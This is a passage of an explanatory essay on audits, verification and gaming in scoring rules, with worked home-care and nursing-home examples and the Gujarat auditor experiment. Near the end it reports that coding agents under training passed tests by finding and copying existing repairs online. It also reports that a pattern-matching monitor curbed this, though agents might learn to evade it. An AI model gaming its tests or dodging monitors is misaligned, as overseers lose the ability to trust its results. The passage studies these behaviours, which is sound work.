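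The test has limits. Phone habits explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about 3 dollars. The comparison between visible rules rests on 252 weekly results for the ordinary rule and 216 for the robust one. People's responses were noisy, and those who had to act like high earners without seeing the rule often changed their habits in the wrong direction. The robust rule did slightly better even when the rules were secret, perhaps because it gave less weight to every phone habit, so some of its advantage may not come from predicting manipulation. These figures are from the 2020 version of the study. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) is a later revision.

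The model also leaves out changes that affect the outcome itself. Someone who makes more calls to look rich does not become richer, so the Kenyan result applies to gaming and not to induced need. To apply the method to a need score, a designer would have to know how easily people can become needier, and could hardly find out by paying them to do it. Expert judgement might help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. The costs of changing behaviour implied by these predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75, but were generally too low. For a need score, underestimating these costs would be safer than overestimating them, because the designer would give features less weight than necessary, which would make it less profitable to make people needier.

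## Checking records and checking how a state came about

A scoring rule can allow for the cost of lying, but an office can also raise that cost by checking some claims and punishing people for false ones. Suppose a false record brings in a gain of g. The office audits each record with probability p, and anyone it catches loses the gain and pays a penalty f as well. On average a liar then makes (1 − p)g − pf, so lying does not pay if

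p(g + f) ≥ g.

The home-care company gains 300 euros a month by recording a need of 7 for a client whose need is 4. If it has to repay the 300 euros and pay a fine of 1,200 euros, the municipality can deter it by auditing one file in five, because 0.2 × 1,500 = 300. In the first example, the municipality had to audit one in four because the company paid the fine but kept the 300 euros.

Laws and contracts often cap the penalty, and the municipality then has to audit more.

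| Penalty on top of repayment | Share of files to audit |
|---|---|
| 1,200 euros | 20% |
| 300 euros | 50% |
| 100 euros | 75% |
| None | 100% |

If an audit costs 40 euros, auditing enough of 1,000 files to deter false records costs 8,000 euros a month with the highest penalty and 30,000 with the penalty capped at 100 euros. A fixed penalty also deters big lies less than small ones. Recording a 10 instead of a 4 gains the company 600 euros, so even with the fine of 1,200 euros, the municipality would have to audit one file in three. With a fine of four times the gain, auditing one file in five would be enough for lies of any size. If an audit finds only half of the false records, the municipality has to do twice as many audits. With audits as rare as Medicare's have been, only a very large penalty would deter false records.

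An office that cannot raise the penalty for lying can make honesty more rewarding. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies how to award a single prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner by lot. Suppose the prize is 300 euros and the office can take back only 200 from a liar. If it shortlists a third of the people who admit to a low need, each of them has a third of a liar's chance of winning but would keep 300 euros rather than 100, so lying brings no advantage. When there are few applicants, the highest claim wins, but the office limits how high or low a claim can go.

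### Spreading a few audits over many claims

Most offices have the staff to check only a limited number of claims, so a liar's chance of being audited depends on how many other claims look suspicious. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) studies this problem for services such as housing for homeless people. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) mentions reports from Los Angeles that people lied about themselves to get a better score for such services.

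In their model, an agency computes a score from things it already knows, such as welfare payments, and things applicants tell it, such as past drug use. It can audit up to B people, and it announces how it will choose them. Help is worth 1 to each applicant, and anyone caught lying loses it and pays a penalty c. Applicants lose nothing else by lying. Without audits, the agency can make everyone honest only by ignoring what applicants tell it.

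Suppose first that everyone with a score above a threshold gets help, and the agency wants to minimise the most that anyone could gain by lying when everybody else is honest. Estornell and colleagues prove that it should give every suspicious claim the same chance of an audit. A claim is suspicious if the reported score is above the threshold but the true score, as far as the agency knows, might be below it. The agency should not audit people who would qualify whatever they said, and it should always audit a claim that cannot be true. Equal chances are best because all lies that get someone over the threshold are worth the same, so people would tell whichever ones the agency audited less often.

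For example, three applicants might each seek a grant of 300 euros from an agency that can do one audit. One applicant is thinking of lying. The other two are honest, but each has a 50 per cent chance of making a claim that looks suspicious.

| Honest claims that look suspicious | Probability | Liar's chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 25% | 1/3 |

Overall, the liar faces an audit with a probability of about 58 per cent, so a penalty of 215 euros is enough. If both of the others always had suspicious claims, the probability would fall to one in three and the penalty would have to be 600 euros.

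When the agency gives a fixed number of places, k, to the applicants with the highest scores, it can use all B of its audits on the winners and check each with probability B/k. If a caught liar loses the place and pays a penalty of c times its value, applicants gain nothing on average by lying when (1 + c)B/k is at least 1. With 20 places worth 300 euros each and five audits, the penalty must be at least 900 euros, however many people apply.

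If the penalty is lower, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with four applicants. Whether a lie wins a place now depends on what the other applicants report, and the agency should not use audits on lies that would hardly ever win. Auditing all winners equally is still reasonable. With a penalty of 600 euros in the example, the largest possible gain from lying is at most 75 euros higher than under the best policy. Equal audits are also optimal if the agency wants honesty to be every applicant's best choice whatever the others report.

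Calculating how much someone could still gain by lying is even harder. In general, it requires counting all the combinations of features that would look suspicious, and no fast exact method is known even for two applicants. With a threshold, the agency can get a good estimate by simulating many groups of applicants, if it can tell which claims are suspicious. The model also assumes that the agency knows how common each combination of features is and that an audit always exposes a lie.

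### Checking only when it is worth the cost

An agency that cannot impose fines can still refuse a place to anyone it catches lying. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) finds the best rule when the agency has one place to give and each check has a cost. The agency picks a favoured applicant and a threshold, then subtracts the cost of checking each applicant from the value they claim. If no other applicant's result is above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the place without a check. Otherwise, the agency checks the applicant with the highest result, who gets the place only if the claim is true.

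Suppose a municipality has one place in a nursing home, and companies A and B each propose a client. Each client's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a check costs the municipality the equivalent of 0.8 points of need. It favours A. Because both clients cost the same to check, B's client has to have a claimed need above t, where

the integral of F(x) from 0 to t = 0.8.

F(x) is the probability that the need of A's client is below x, which here is x/10. The integral is therefore t²/20, and t is 4. If B claims 4 or less, A's client gets the place without a check. If B claims 7 and A claims 5, the municipality checks B's client.

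B cannot gain by exaggerating, because its client can get the place only after a check. A cannot gain either. If B claims 4 or less, A's client gets the place whatever A claims, and if B claims more, A's client can get it only if a check confirms A's claim. The average need of the client who gets the place, minus the average cost of checks, is 6.08. Always checking the higher claim would give 5.87, and drawing lots would give 5.

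Under this rule, the agency should, other things being equal, favour the applicant who is most expensive to check, because it checks that one least often. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that applicants may therefore gain by making themselves harder to check. A home-care company, for example, might keep confusing files.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Audits don't deter anyone if auditors report what their clients want. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories have to submit a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly 480 dollars), which was less than a proper audit cost at most plants, so the auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

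Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and a random half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning.
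- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

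The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

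Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty comparison plants contributed to this difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the legal limits, where the regulator's penalties were harshest. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

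### When the record is true

When Gujarat's plants could no longer rely on false readings, some of them reduced their pollution. This was good for the public because the regulator rewarded low pollution. If the criterion rewards need, the same pressure can lead a company that would have recorded a false 7 to neglect a client until the 7 is accurate.

An audit of the record cannot prevent this. Let d be the probability that an audit exposes what the company did. The deterrence condition then becomes

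p × d × (g + f) ≥ g.

If an auditor only compares the file with the client's condition, d is zero for a neglected client, because the two agree. Even if the municipality audits every file, no fine is large enough to deter neglect. The nursing-home rule has the same weakness. If company B neglects its client until her need reaches 9, the check confirms the 9 and she gets the place.

Surprise visits help only with states that the company creates for a short time. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have turned on its filters for the day and produced a low but accurate reading. An unannounced visit would catch this, or an aide who had hidden a client's walking frame. It would not reveal why a client had lost her strength over several months.

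To deter neglect, the municipality has to investigate how the need arose, and its findings will sometimes be wrong. Letting a client's need rise from 4 to 7 through neglect earned the company an extra 120 euros a month. If an investigation detects neglect one time in five and the fine is 1,200 euros, the municipality has to investigate about 45 per cent of such cases. If it also wrongly blames the company for 5 per cent of declines caused by illness, an honest company can expect to pay about 27 euros a month in undeserved fines for each client who declines that far. With heavier fines, the municipality could investigate fewer cases, but the expected undeserved fines would stay about the same. Better evidence about the cause of each decline would reduce them.

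### Comparing similar clients

Comparing a client with similar clients of other companies can provide evidence of neglect. Suppose clients with a need of 4 get worse by half a point over a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About one in twenty would then get worse by 3 points or more without neglect, so a single rise from 4 to 7 is only weak evidence of it.

Averages are more informative. For a company with 50 such clients, the average change would normally vary by about 0.2 points from year to year. If the company neglected ten of them and raised each one's need by 3 points, the average would rise by 0.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If it neglected only two, the average would rise by 0.12 and nobody would notice. The municipality can therefore use this comparison to detect widespread neglect, but not to prove what happened to one woman.

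The comparison can also mislead if some companies attract clients whose health is about to decline. Assigning clients at random would solve that, as long as companies could not turn them away. A harder problem arises if every company responds to the incentive in the same way, as nearly all heart transplant centres did after the rules changed in 2018. Comparing centres with each other would have missed most of this shift, which was visible only in comparison with earlier years.

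The municipality could avoid this problem by paying each company a flat fee for a random half of its clients and a fee based on need for the other half. If clients in the second group declined faster, the payment rule would be the likely cause, since the same company looked after both groups. Duflo and colleagues used the same logic when they compared audit firms working under both systems.

All these comparisons need scores that the companies cannot influence, so the municipality should choose and pay the assessors itself and have others repeat some of the assessments, as in Gujarat. This gives the municipality scores it can compare, and someone outside the company sees the client regularly and can ask why she has stopped walking, though it doesn't expose neglect by itself. Separating these roles is harder in transplant medicine, because the doctor who decides whether a patient needs a pump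 also wants a heart for that patient.

### Following the steps that led to the result

Investigators can also check what the optimiser did before reaching the rewarded state. For example, the stricter rule for balloon pumps requires evidence that drugs failed first. A municipality could check the company's visit records for cancelled walks.

Software makes this kind of inspection easier, because a computer can log every action. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen language models used such logs to train coding agents, which are programs that repair and extend software. The developers gave an agent a real software project with a known fault and rewarded it if the repaired project passed a set of tests. But an agent could pass by finding the original programmers' repair online and copying it. The tests would not detect this, because the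 copied repair would work.

The team first tried to remove these opportunities. They deleted later versions of the project from its history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. Some shortcuts remained, and in about 4 per cent of attempts the agent looked for an existing solution. Of those attempts, 72 per cent passed the tests, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. Training on test results alone would therefore tend to reinforce searching for existing solutions.

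They then added a monitor that examined the commands, files, internet connections and edits in each attempt. If these matched a list of suspicious patterns, the agent received less reward. From time to time, another AI agent reviewed a sample of attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

When the agent was trained with the monitor, the share of its attempts on three collections of software problems that passed using a suspicious shortcut fell from more than a quarter to less than 1 per cent. The share that passed without one rose from about 40 to about 60 per cent. The total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so anyone looking only at the tests would have thought the monitor had made the agent worse. When the agent was trained without the monitor, it still passed many tests, but its success without shortcuts dropped sharply.

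These results probably overstate the improvement, because the team used the monitor itself to count the shortcuts. Any trick it missed was counted as a legitimate success. Training against a monitor may also teach an agent to use tricks that the monitor doesn't detect, so the team kept updating the list. The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward remains effective as agents become more capable.

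A home-care company has more ways to avoid such inspection, because its aides write the visit records. If they cancel a walk but record that it took place, the municipality can check the record by asking the client or looking at the aide's phone location. The original deterrence condition then applies. If the aides truthfully record that they cancelled the walk because of rain, the municipality has to find out whether they cancel more walks than other companies' aides do in the same weather.
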